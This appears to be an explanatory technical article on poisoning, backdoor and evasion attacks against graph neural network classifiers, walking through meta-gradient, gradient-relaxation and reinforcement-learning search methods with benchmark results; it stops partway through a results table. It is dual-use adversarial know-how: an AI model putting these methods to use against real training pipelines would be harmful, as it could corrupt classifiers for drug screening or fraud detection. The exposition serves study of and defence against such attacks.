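# Poisoning attacks on graph classifiers, and the use of reinforcement learning to find poisoned training graphs

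## Graph classifiers and what an attacker can change in their training data

A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In a graph of a forum thread, the nodes are users, and an edge joins two users if one has replied to the other. A graph classifier is a model that gives a whole graph a single label. For example, it might label a molecule as toxic or harmless, or a thread as question-and-answer or general discussion. Most current graph classifiers are graph neural networks (GNNs), which learn from a training set of graphs that people or laboratory tests have already labelled.

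In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of the training graphs or their labels before training, so that the resulting model makes more errors or responds to a hidden signal. Choosing the alterations is a hard search problem, partly because an edge is either present or absent and can't be changed by small amounts. Some researchers therefore search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward which action to take next.

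### One molecule through the network

Without its hydrogens, which chemical datasets often leave out, ethanol is a chain of three atoms: carbon, carbon, oxygen. Each atom starts with a feature vector, (1, 0) for carbon and (0, 1) for oxygen.

A GNN then runs rounds of message passing, in which every node updates its vector from the vectors of its neighbours. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write round $k$ for a node $v$ with neighbours $N(v)$ as

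$$a_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}^{(k)}\left(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

where $h_v^{(k)}$ is the node's vector after the round. Architectures differ in how they fill in the two functions. The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which Xu and colleagues introduced and which many attack papers use as their victim model, takes sums:

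$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\left((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\, h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\right)$$

The MLP is a small ordinary neural network, and $\epsilon$ sets how much a node's own vector counts. With $\epsilon = 0$ and no MLP, in one round for ethanol the end carbon adds its neighbour's (1, 0) to its own and gets (2, 0). The middle carbon, which has two neighbours, gets (2, 1), and the oxygen gets (1, 1).

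To label the molecule, the network needs one vector instead of three. The readout, also called pooling, produces it:

$$h_G = \mathrm{READOUT}\left(\{h_v^{(K)} : v \in G\}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the last round. If the readout is a sum, ethanol becomes (5, 2). A final classifier turns this vector into a label. Suppose training has produced the rule "subtract the second number from the first, and assign class A if the result is above 2". Ethanol scores 3, so its label is class A.

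Now move one bond, so that the end carbon hangs on the oxygen instead of on the other carbon. The chain is carbon, oxygen, carbon, which is dimethyl ether, a different substance made of the same atoms. Both carbons now get (1, 1), the oxygen gets (2, 1), and the readout gives (4, 3). The score drops to 1 and the label flips. (Summing the atoms without any message passing would give (2, 1) for both molecules, so the bonds matter only because of the message passing.)

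A real network runs several rounds, and after $k$ rounds a node's vector depends on everything up to $k$ edges away. Changing one edge can therefore alter the vectors of a whole neighbourhood before the readout merges them, by an amount that depends on the architecture. Xu and colleagues gave every node the same starting vector in a two-class task on Reddit threads, and found that networks averaging over neighbours scored 50%, no better than guessing, while GIN scored about 92%. The average of identical vectors is the same vector whatever the edges are, so an attacker who edits edges cannot change the output of an averaging network when all nodes start with the same vector.

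### Many graphs instead of one

Much of the research on attacking GNNs concerns a different task, node classification, in which the model labels individual nodes, for example by marking users in a social network as real or fake. The training set is usually one large graph with labels on some of its nodes. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this setting transductive because the nodes the model will have to label are already in the graph during training. An attacker who adds an edge near a target node can affect that node directly through message passing.

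Separate training graphs share no edges, so altering one affects the prediction for another only through the weights learned in training. The attacker therefore has to change the model itself. *BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) adds that graph classification is harder to attack because the attacker must shift a graph-level vector that combines all the node and edge information, whereas a node-level attack can concentrate on a single node. In a Reddit thread of 430 users, for example, each user contributes about 1/430 of the final vector if the readout is an average.

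When the training data contains many graphs instead of one, the attacker also has to choose which graphs to alter. With 987 training graphs and permission to alter 49 of them, there are more than $10^{80}$ ways to pick the 49. The attacker can then add or remove an edge between any two nodes in each chosen graph, and a graph of 63 nodes has 1,953 such pairs.

### What attackers aim at, edit and know

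In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a graph that a trained model is about to classify, as with the moved bond above, and the model's weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data, which changes the weights the model learns. Poisoning is harder to plan because the attacker can see an edit's effect only after a training run. Formally, it is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation nested inside another.

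Untargeted poisoning aims to lower a model's accuracy on clean graphs across the board. A backdoor attack instead teaches the model to give a chosen label whenever a planted pattern, the trigger, is present, and leaves its other answers unchanged. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) explains that preserving accuracy on clean graphs matters because a defender who checks the model on clean validation graphs would notice a large loss of accuracy and might never deploy it.

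Data owners who publish a collection of graphs but don't want others to train on it can alter the graphs so that models fitted to them do badly on clean graphs. Researchers call the altered graphs unlearnable. *MUGEN* (Liu, Zhao and Liu, 2026) distinguishes this from untargeted poisoning because unlearnable graphs, unlike untargeted poisons, must appear easy to fit during training. The alterations plant a shortcut between graph and label, which the model learns instead of the real pattern.

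An attacker can add, delete or move edges, attach new nodes, change node features, or change labels. Most attacks combine a few of these. Zhang and colleagues rewire part of a graph and change its label. Khan and colleagues also change the label, but they attach new nodes and keep the original structure. A clean-label attack leaves the labels as they were, which makes the poisoning harder to spot if someone inspects the data by hand. Liu and colleagues change only node features. Where the features are categories, such as atom types, they allow at most one changed node for every ten edges in the graph.

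The edits an attacker can realistically make depend on the domain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an online shop, where changing links between existing customers requires breaking into servers or accounts, but anyone can register a new account. Molecules are more constrained, since any chemist and most software would notice a carbon atom with five bonds.

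Attackers also differ in what they know. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters. In the black-box setting, the parameters are hidden, but the attacker may still see some of the data or be able to send graphs to the model and get its predictions. Dai and colleagues class poisoning as black-box by nature, because the parameters don't exist yet when the attacker acts. This is true of the final weights, but an attacker who knows the architecture, the training recipe and the full training set still has a large advantage over one who knows none of them. Attackers usually make up for missing knowledge by training a surrogate model to stand in for the victim, then poisoning the data to hurt the surrogate. Khan and colleagues assume an attacker with close to the minimum knowledge, who can alter a small part of the training data but doesn't know the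 architecture, the weights or the training settings.

### Measuring an attack

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues on detecting fake Twitter accounts illustrates the standard measures. Each graph contained one user, their followers and the accounts that user followed, and was labelled fake or genuine. The researchers trained on 987 graphs and tested on 494.

The budget is the limit on what the attacker may change, here the number of graphs and the amount of editing in each. The researchers altered 5% of the training graphs, about 49. This share is the poisoning rate, which they call "poisoning intensity". In each altered graph, they rewired 13 randomly chosen nodes into a trigger pattern and set the label to "genuine".

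The clean accuracy drop, which is the accuracy lost on unaltered test graphs, was 2 percentage points, from 71% to 69%. That is about ten of the 494 test graphs. The sampling error on each accuracy figure is also about 2 points, so the drop is barely distinguishable from zero.

For a backdoor, the attack success rate is the share of triggered test graphs that receive the attacker's label. The researchers planted the trigger in the 245 test graphs of fake accounts, and the poisoned model classified 82% of them as genuine. A clean model misclassified 19% of the same accounts without the trigger, so the attack added 63 points. In a parallel test on Bitcoin transactions, the success rate was 78% and the clean model's baseline was 40%, a difference of 38 points. For evasion attacks, the same term means the share of graphs whose predicted label changes, so the two kinds of figures aren't comparable.

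### The benchmark datasets

Most experiments in this field use datasets from *TUDataset* (Morris, Kriege and colleagues, 2020), a collection of more than 120 graph datasets from chemistry, biology, computer vision and social networks. The table lists some of the common ones, with the accuracy that Xu and colleagues obtained with GIN and its standard deviation over ten test folds.

| Dataset | One graph is | Label | Graphs | Average nodes | GIN accuracy (%) |
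|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | a molecule | mutagenic or not | 188 | 17.9 | 89.4 ± 5.6 |
| IMDB-BINARY | an actor's network of co-stars | film genre | 1,000 | 19.8 | 75.1 ± 5.1 |
| PROTEINS | a protein | enzyme or not | 1,113 | 39.1 | 76.2 ± 2.8 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | a discussion thread | discussion or question-and-answer | 2,000 | 429.6 | 92.4 ± 2.5 |
| NCI1 | a molecule | active or not in a drug screen | 4,110 | 29.8 | 82.7 ± 1.7 |
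| COLLAB | a researcher's network of co-authors | one of three fields of physics | 5,000 | 74.5 | 80.2 ± 1.9 |

These numbers are small by the standards of machine learning, and the results are noisy. Splitting MUTAG into ten folds leaves 18 or 19 test graphs in each, so misclassifying one more graph lowers a fold's accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues judged a validation set of 18 graphs too unstable to use, so they chose the length of training by the best cross-validated accuracy, which probably inflates their reported accuracy slightly. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues single out MUTAG as a source of unreliable comparisons, but *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025), which assesses 13 datasets, finds that MUTAG has decent structural diversity and does not rule it out as a good benchmark for some other task.

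Smaller datasets give noisier accuracy measurements. Morris and colleagues repeated ten-fold cross-validation ten times for several methods. For a standard non-neural method, accuracy on the 600 protein graphs of the ENZYMES dataset had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across the hundred runs, compared with 0.3 points on a set of 203,088 Reddit threads. If a poisoning experiment reports a three-point accuracy drop on one ten-fold test split of MUTAG, that drop is smaller than the effect of misclassifying one more graph.

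Adding more graphs would not fix every problem with these datasets. *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2019) found that no GNN it tested beat a baseline that ignores edges on any of three protein datasets, PROTEINS, ENZYMES and D&D. If edges contribute that little to accuracy, an attack that only edits edges has little useful information to destroy there, and a weak result may reflect the dataset more than the attack. In a related finding, *Graph Contrastive Learning versus Untrained Baselines* (Khanna, Gökmen and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few fixed statistics per graph (node count, average degree and a coarse histogram of degrees) rivalled elaborately pretrained networks on seven datasets from the collection. Some datasets also contain structurally identical graphs with different labels, according to an analysis of 54 datasets cited in *State of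 the Art and Potentialities of Graph-level Learning* (2023), so the "clean" data can hold contradictions before any attack.

Larger datasets exist, such as OGBG-MOLHIV, a molecular dataset with 41,127 graphs, and a collection built for malware research, which has over 1.2 million. But researchers still use the small ones. Liu and colleagues tested their unlearnable graphs on MUTAG, ENZYMES and PROTEINS in 2026, and *Path-Based Gradient Boosting for Graph-Level Prediction* (2026) used the TUDataset collection for a new classifier unrelated to attacks.

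### How poisoned graphs could get in

Zhang and colleagues suggest crowdsourcing as one route for an attack, since some of the users who supply training graphs can supply poisoned ones. Scraped data can also be poisoned. In the Reddit datasets, an edge means that one user answered another, so a few accounts could add edges to a future training graph by replying to each other, although they would not control the label. Chemical data is vulnerable in a different way, because rechecking a suspicious label would be expensive. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* that reliable labels are expensive and scarce in drug discovery because they require laboratory tests.

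An attacker may not need access to the training data. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (Wang, Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies models that generate graphs, and assumes an attacker who fine-tunes a backdoor into a public pretrained model. Developers who build classifiers on downloaded models would face the same risk.

These examples are all hypothetical, including Dai and colleagues' backdoored drug-evaluation model that rates a useless compound as effective. None is based on a documented case of someone poisoning a deployed graph classifier.

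## Why gradient methods fit discrete graphs badly

Gradient descent trains a neural network by computing how a slight change to each weight would affect the loss, a number that grows with the model's errors. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Attackers can run the same calculation on the input of an image classifier and shift each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. They cannot shift an edge slightly, because it is either present or absent. Poisoning attacks have the further difficulty that an edit does damage only through a whole training run.

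### Damage that appears only after training

Write $\hat G_1, \dots, \hat G_N$ for the training graphs after the attacker's edits, $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for their labels, $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ for the loss on one graph. Whoever trains the model looks for the weights

$$\theta^*(\hat G) = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\left(f_\theta(\hat G_i), y_i\right)$$

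The attacker wants those weights to do badly on a set $T$ of clean graphs:

$$\max_{(\hat G_1, \dots, \hat G_N)\, \in\, \Phi} \; \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(G, y) \in T} L\left(f_{\theta^*(\hat G)}(G), y\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of edits that the budget allows. The attacker controls only the outer problem, but its objective depends on $\theta^*$, the solution of the inner problem. *GraphCloak* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses essentially this formulation for graph classification, and *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) uses its counterpart for node classification. The labels stay fixed, so the formula describes a clean-label attack. An attacker who can also relabel graphs would maximise over the labels too.

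The attacker usually doesn't have $T$, since it stands for graphs the model will classify later. Zügner and Günnemann offer two substitutes. One is to maximise the loss on the training data, on the reasoning that a model that can't fit its training data will probably do badly on other data. (An overfitted model can have a low training loss and still make many errors on new data.) The other is to train a model on the clean data, treat its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as their labels, and maximise the loss on those nodes. That works for node classification because the unlabelled nodes are in the same graph as the labelled ones. To do the same to a graph classifier, the attacker would need extra graphs from the same source.

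### Counting the candidates

No formula gives $\theta^*$ for a neural network, so measuring exactly how much damage an edit does requires training on the edited data. Flipping a node pair means adding the edge if it is missing and deleting it if it is there. A graph of 30 nodes has $30 \cdot 29 / 2 = 435$ node pairs, and there are $435 \cdot 434 \cdot 433 / 6$, or about 13.6 million, ways to flip three of them. If a training run takes ten seconds, trying them all takes more than four years for a single graph.

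The attacker also has to choose which graphs to poison. Holding out a fifth of MUTAG's 188 molecules for testing leaves 150 training graphs, and there are about 1.2 quadrillion ways to pick 10 of them. If each of the ten has 30 nodes and gets three edge flips, the number of distinct attacks passes $10^{86}$. One training run per candidate wouldn't reliably identify the best attack, because training starts from random weights and the accuracy varies from run to run.

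A greedy attacker can avoid searching through combinations of flips by choosing one flip at a time and keeping it. With 150 graphs of 30 nodes there are 65,250 single flips, so if each takes ten seconds to test, the first choice takes about a week and thirty choices take more than seven months. One gradient calculation scores all 65,250 flips, so researchers have kept trying to use gradients even though edges don't vary continuously.

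### Treating an edge as a number

The standard method, called continuous relaxation, replaces the yes-or-no edge with a weight $a$ between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). At $a = 0.3$, the edge passes on 30% of its message. No such edge exists in the real data, but allowing fractional weights lets the attacker take a derivative.

Take a node that averages over its neighbours and has one neighbour, of value 0. The attacker considers joining it to a new neighbour of value 1, with edge weight $a$. The node's new value is

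$$\frac{1 \cdot 0 + a \cdot 1}{1 + a} = \frac{a}{1+a}$$

The slope of this function is $1/(1+a)^2$, which equals 1 at $a = 0$, so the gradient predicts that adding the edge will raise the node's value by 1. The true increase is $1/2$, because the second neighbour also enlarges the denominator. When the same edge is deleted, the gradient underestimates the change. The slope at $a = 1$ is $1/4$, so the predicted fall is $1/4$, but the true fall is $1/2$.

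This kind of error matters because it affects some candidates more than others. Suppose another node has five neighbours of value 0, and the attacker can join it to a neighbour of value 4. The slope there is $4/5$ and the true change is $4/6$. The gradient ranks the first edge higher (1 against 0.8), although the second has a larger true effect (0.67 against 0.5). Edits to the same node also interact. Adding two neighbours of value 1 to the first node has a predicted effect of 2 but a true effect of $2/3$.

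How accurately the slope predicts the effect of flipping an edge depends on the architecture. In a network that sums over neighbours, a single round without nonlinear layers is linear in the edge variable $a$, so the slope gives the exact effect. With more rounds, messages cross the same edge more than once, so powers of $a$ appear and the slope is only an approximation.

### GradArgmax

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses this relaxation in GradArgmax, one of the earliest attacks on graph classifiers. GradArgmax is a white-box evasion attack, so the attacker can compute the trained model's gradients. For one graph and a budget of $m$ edits, it works as follows.

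1. Attach a coefficient $a_{uv}$ to every pair of nodes, including pairs with no edge, and multiply each message between $u$ and $v$ by it. Set the coefficient to 1 for existing edges and 0 for the rest, so the model's prediction doesn't change.
2. Run the graph through the model and compute the loss for the correct label.
3. Work backwards through the network to get the derivative of the loss for every coefficient, adding up the contributions of all $K$ rounds:

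$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{uv}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial h^{(k)}}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial h^{(k)}}{\partial a_{uv}}$$

4. Take the pairs with the largest derivatives in absolute value. Add the edge where the derivative is positive and delete it where the derivative is negative. A positive derivative on an edge that already exists allows no move.
5. Reject any edit that would change the graph's true label, and stop after $m$ edits.

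Step 3 produces a number for every pair of nodes, so the computation grows at least quadratically with the number of nodes. Dai, Li and colleagues conclude that GradArgmax can't scale to large graphs without further approximation. A 30-node molecule needs only 435 numbers, but a Reddit thread of 430 users needs about 92,000.

The more serious problem was the quality of the gradient. In an experiment where the network had to count the connected components (separate pieces) of random graphs, GradArgmax did much less damage overall than attacks that used only the model's outputs. Dai, Li and colleagues suggest that pooling could be one reason. Backpropagation through the pooling step spreads the derivative over every node, so the values for most node pairs come out similar. In node classification, the loss depends on one node's prediction, so the derivative isn't spread out this way, and GradArgmax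 performed almost as well as an exhaustive search over single-edge deletions.

The toy network from the ethanol example bears the explanation out, and also shows where it stops. With one round of summing and a sum readout, the graph's vector is

$$h_G = \sum_v x_v + \sum_{u<v} a_{uv}\,(x_u + x_v)$$

where $x_v$ is the starting vector of node $v$. The derivative of the score for a pair depends only on the two nodes' starting vectors. Under the rule "first number minus second", it is 2 for the carbon–carbon pair in ethanol and 0 for both carbon–oxygen pairs. If all nodes start with the same vector, every pair in the graph gets exactly the same derivative, and the gradient gives no reason to prefer one edge over another.

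A second round breaks the tie, but only through the nodes' degrees (their numbers of neighbours). With a starting value of 1 everywhere, the derivative for a pair is $2(2 + d_u + d_v)$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the degrees. Two nodes in the same component therefore get the same score as two nodes in different components if their degrees match, although a component-counting classifier has to tell those cases apart. Real networks have learned weights and nonlinear layers, so their gradients are less uniform. On molecules with informative atom types, pooling should hurt less than it did on random graphs.

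### Differentiating through the training run

GradArgmax holds the model's weights fixed, which is right for evasion and wrong for poisoning. Zügner and Günnemann kept the weights in the calculation by treating the graph as a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training whose effect on the final result one can differentiate. If training consists of $T$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$,

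$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_{\theta_t} L_{\text{train}}(f_{\theta_t}(G))$$

then the final weights $\theta_T$ are an ordinary, if very long, function of the graph $G$. Following the chain rule back through all the steps gives what they call the meta-gradient:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{atk}}}{dG} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial f}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial G} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dG}\right)$$

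$L_{\text{atk}}$ is the attacker's loss. The left term in the brackets is the graph's direct effect on the prediction, and the right term is its effect through the weights.

In graph classification, the direct term disappears if the attacker measures damage on separate clean graphs, because editing a training graph doesn't change them. For example, suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and outputs $\theta s$ for a graph with readout $s$. Training takes one step of size $1/4$ from $\theta = 0$, on one training graph with target 1 and squared loss, which gives $\theta = s/2$. If the training graph's readout is $1 + a$, where $a$ is the weight of one of its edges, then $\theta = (1+a)/2$. A clean test graph with readout 1 then gets an output of 1 if the training graph has that edge ($a = 1$) and $1/2$ if it doesn't ($a = 0$). This difference comes entirely from the weight term, so a method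 that treated $\theta$ as fixed would compute a gradient of zero for every edit.

The attack is greedy. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the current graph for 100 steps, computes the meta-gradient, and reverses its sign for existing edges so that a high score always indicates a harmful flip. They then flip the allowed node pair with the highest score and retrain the surrogate from scratch. An attack of 30 flips therefore takes 30 training runs, whereas the greedy attacker without gradients would need millions on a large graph.

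Zügner and Günnemann tested the attack on citation networks, where the task is to predict each paper's topic. On Cora-ML, which has 2,810 papers, a standard GNN trained on the clean graph misclassified 16.6% of the unlabelled nodes. Adding or removing edges, with the number of changes equal to 5% of the original edge count, raised the error rate to 24.5%. A first-order approximation that ignores how the weights depend on the graph raised it to only 17.2%, so nearly all of the damage came from the part of the gradient that passes through training. A model trained on the clean graph lost only about 2 points of accuracy when applied to a graph with a quarter of its edges changed, while a model trained on the altered graph classified only about half of the nodes correctly on the clean one.

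Full unrolling stores every intermediate set of weights and a number for each node pair, and its running time grows with $T$ times the square of the number of nodes. These requirements limited the unmodified method to graphs of roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. Versions that need less computation do surprisingly well. A heuristic that adds up the gradients at each training step, without following them back through earlier steps, reached an error rate of 21.8% on Cora-ML, about two thirds of the full method's damage. Cutting the surrogate's training from 100 steps to 10 made the attack stronger on Cora-ML (29.7% error) and weaker on Citeseer (29.9% against 34.6%).

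According to *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026), meta-gradients remain the dominant approach to untargeted poisoning of node classifiers. Much of the later work repairs the gradient signal rather than replacing it. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, for example, a node's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $1 - q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The contribution is largest for nodes that the model already gets confidently wrong, so the attacker wastes flips on them. A loss introduced in 2023 makes the contribution proportional to $q(1-q)$ instead, which is largest at $q = 0.5$, where a flip can still change the outcome. Peng and Xu use a different loss that also focuses on uncertain nodes but gives a stronger signal for them.

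### Projected gradient descent

Greedy edge flipping can't undo an early mistake. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, instead kept the relaxed edges fractional for most of the attack. They were responding to the suggestion, which they attributed to Dai, Li and colleagues among others, that continuous optimisation doesn't directly apply to edge edits.

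Their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), gives each node pair a number between 0 and 1 for how far to flip it. Each round, it takes a gradient step on all the numbers at once, then projects them back within the budget by subtracting the same amount from each and clipping the results to between 0 and 1. If the budget is one flip and the numbers for three pairs are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, subtracting 0.25 gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 1. After 200 rounds, the method treats the numbers as probabilities, draws 20 random sets of flips, and keeps the most damaging set within the budget.

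In an evasion attack on a fixed model, again with 5% of edges changed, PGD raised the error rate on the Cora citation network from 18.2% to 28.0%, compared with 25.2% for a greedy gradient attack. To attack a model that retrains, the researchers alternated between updating the weights and updating the edge flips, and got results close to those of the meta-gradient attack. But they warned that this process may leave the weights poorly trained, which would make the attack look more effective than it is.

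*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) reports that the alternating version does worse than computing an evasion attack and training a model on the resulting graph. In its node classification tests, meta-gradient attacks almost always beat this kind of transfer, and running PGD on the meta-gradients often beat greedy flipping. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) also found that attacks using meta-gradients generally did more damage than PGD without them, but they required substantial computing resources.

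These methods need a good deal of hand-tuning. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that PGD on meta-gradients could stall unless they started it from the output of another attack. Against one defended model, they used PGD to attack a trained copy, but the edge flips it found worked only if the victim trained with the same random seed. The flips worked with other seeds once they optimised against several copies trained with different seeds. Their two main caveats for PGD on graphs are its poor scaling and the gap between relaxed and real edges.

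### Flips that make graphs easier to fit

GraphCloak brings edge gradients to the poisoning of graph classifiers. Its purpose is to make a dataset unlearnable, and it avoids the hard bilevel problem by solving an easier one:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \min_{\delta_i \preceq c} \; L\left(f_\theta(G_i \oplus \delta_i), y_i\right)$$

where $\delta_i$ is a set of at most $c$ flips applied to graph $i$. Both minimisations pull the same way. The flips make each graph easier to classify correctly, which plants the shortcut that unlearnable graphs depend on.

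Liu, Fan and colleagues solve the inner part with GradArgmax, with the signs reversed. For each batch of graphs, it deletes existing edges with a positive derivative and adds missing edges with a negative one, largest first. It stops when it reaches the budget, or earlier if no remaining flip would lower the loss. It then takes a training step on the altered batch and moves to the next batch, for up to 5,000 steps on the smaller datasets. The budget is 10% of the number of edges or 5% of the number of nodes squared, whichever is smaller, so a 30-node graph with 35 edges gets three flips.

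The scheme needs neither separate clean graphs nor a full training run for each candidate, because it updates the weights and the flips together. It is still slow. On COLLAB, a dataset of 5,000 co-author networks, generating the flips took more than $10^5$ seconds (over a day), while planting ready-made subgraphs took about $10^3$. Training on the flipped graphs lowers a model's accuracy, but on some datasets random flips lowered it nearly as much, so it is hard to say how much information the edge gradients contributed.

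### Costs and limits

Zügner and Günnemann list three challenges on the poster for their 2019 paper: the number of possible perturbations, the discreteness of the graph, and the training run inside the optimisation problem.

The difficulty of differentiating through the training run seems to be computational, and truncating training reduces the computation. Truncation is also used outside poisoning. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) uses meta-gradients with only a few inner steps to reconstruct a private graph from a model trained on it. The number of node pairs grows quadratically with the number of nodes, but this is less of a problem for graph classification than for node classification because it applies to each graph separately. If all 4,110 molecules in NCI1 had the average size, they would have about 1.8 million node pairs in total, fewer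 than half of the 3.9 million in Cora-ML, which the meta-gradient attack handled in 2019. These counts don't rule out the same attack on a graph classifier, although the evidence that it works comes from node classification.

The number of possible combinations of flips is a harder limit. Gradients greatly reduce the work of scoring single flips, but none of these methods finds the best set of flips or measures how far its set is from the best one. Edits interact, as the two new neighbours did in the averaging example, so a greedy attacker who picks one flip at a time can miss a pair that does damage only when both are made.

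Gradients can be used on discrete graphs, but a relaxation gap remains because every gradient attack must at some point turn a slope or a fraction into a whole edge. More computing power doesn't close this gap. The only sure way to check a flip is to make it and measure the result, which works very well when each check takes little compute. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked an already trained model's predictions for single nodes, trying every possible flip and keeping the best one at each step was usually stronger than the gradient methods. Each try took one pass through a fixed network, whereas in a poisoning attack it requires a training run.

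## Reinforcement-learning agents that edit one graph at a time

An attacker can learn from the results of earlier edge flips, even if the only sure way to check a flip is to make it. A reinforcement-learning program, called an agent, makes an edit, receives a score for the result, and gradually learns to choose the kinds of edit that have scored well. It doesn't need gradients from the classifier, so it never has to round a gradient or a fractional edge to a whole edge.

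The first reinforcement-learning agents that edited graphs made evasion attacks, so each check took only one pass through a trained network. The agents that search for poisoned training sets borrowed their design. Reinforcement-learning attacks began by adding and deleting links, according to *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025), and researchers then extended them to injecting fake nodes.

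### Graph editing as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a formal description of a task in which an agent acts repeatedly and each action changes the situation it faces next. For graph editing it has four parts:

- The state is the graph as edited so far.
- An action is one edit, such as flipping a node pair.
- The reward is a number that depends on what the classifier outputs for the edited graph.
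- The episode ends when the agent has used up its budget or, in some designs, as soon as the classifier's label changes.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. This holds for graph editing because the edited graph is the same whatever the order of the flips. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward per episode.

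One way to find a good policy is Q-learning. Let $Q^*(s, a)$ be the total reward the agent collects if it makes edit $a$ in state $s$ and plays perfectly from then on. Then

$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \max_{a'} Q^*(s_{t+1}, a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s_{t+1}$ is the graph after the edit. An agent that knows $Q^*$ only has to pick the action with the highest value.

Suppose a classifier changes its answer only if the attacker adds two particular edges, $e$ and $f$, and the budget is two. The final reward is 1 if the label has changed and −1 otherwise. Adding $e$ alone leaves the label unchanged, so a greedy attacker who checks labels one flip at a time has no reason to keep it. But $Q^*(s_1, e) = 0 + Q^*(s_2, f) = 1$, while every first flip other than $e$ and $f$ has the value −1. An agent can therefore, in principle, find pairs of edits that do damage only together,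 but it has to come across the pair during training or learn from similar pairs in other graphs.

### RL-S2V: choosing an edge one end at a time

Dai, Li and colleagues proposed RL-S2V in the same 2018 paper that introduced GradArgmax. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes it as the first use of reinforcement learning for black-box attacks on graph data. "S2V" stands for structure2vec, the GNN that scores the agent's possible actions.

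The agent makes a fixed number of edits $m$ and receives a reward only at the end, which is 1 if the classifier mislabels the final graph and −1 if it labels the graph correctly. The attacker therefore needs only the classifier's labels. If the classifier also returns confidence scores, its loss on the final graph can be the reward instead. An agent that needs fewer than $m$ edits can use the rest on dummy edges, which have no effect.

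A graph of 50 nodes has 1,225 node pairs, and scoring all of them at every step is expensive. RL-S2V splits each edit into two choices, one for each end of the edge, with a Q-function for each. In the notation of Dai, Li and colleagues, slightly simplified,

$$Q^{1*}(s, u) = \max_{v} Q^{2*}(s, u, v), \qquad Q^{2*}(s, u, v) = r + \max_{u'} Q^{1*}(s', u')$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two ends and $s'$ is the graph after the flip. The agent scores 50 nodes to choose the first end and 50 more to choose the second, so it computes about 100 scores instead of 1,225. For a Reddit thread of 430 users, it computes 860 instead of about 92,000.

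Choosing an edge's two nodes one at a time loses nothing when the values are exact, because the first node's value already reflects the best choice of second node. But a trained network only estimates that value. If its estimate for node 7 is too low, the agent won't pick node 7 first, and it can select the damaging edge between nodes 7 and 31 only by picking node 31 first.

Each score comes from a small network that takes the vectors of the candidate node and the whole graph (the second function also takes the vector of the first node). Dai, Li and colleagues found that one pair of Q-functions was enough for all $m$ steps. They also trained the same pair on all graphs at once, so that what the agent learned would carry over to new graphs. In preliminary trials, Q-learning was more stable than an actor-critic method, which trains the policy directly with the help of a second network that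 predicts the reward.

### The connected-components experiment

To test an attack, researchers need to know that an edit fooled the classifier without changing the correct answer. Dai, Li and colleagues chose a task where a computer can check this. They generated 15,000 random graphs with one, two or three connected components, 5,000 of each, and trained structure2vec classifiers to count the components. Walking through a graph once gives the true count, so the researchers could reject any edit that changed it. The attacker could therefore only add an edge within a component or delete an edge whose two ends stay connected by another route.

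RL-S2V was compared with random edits, GradArgmax and a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm keeps a population of 100 edited versions of a graph and scores each by the classifier's loss. It then combines high-scoring versions, so that each child keeps the edges its parents share and a random selection of those they don't. Mutation then moves one end of an edited edge to another node. Over ten rounds, the algorithm queries the classifier up to about 1,000 times for one graph, and it needs the classifier's confidence scores.

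The table gives the classifier's accuracy (%) on 1,500 test graphs for some of the graph sizes and numbers of message-passing rounds $K$.

| Attack | Needs from the classifier | 15–20 nodes, K=2 | 15–20 nodes, K=5 | 40–50 nodes, K=2 | 40–50 nodes, K=5 | 90–100 nodes, K=2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
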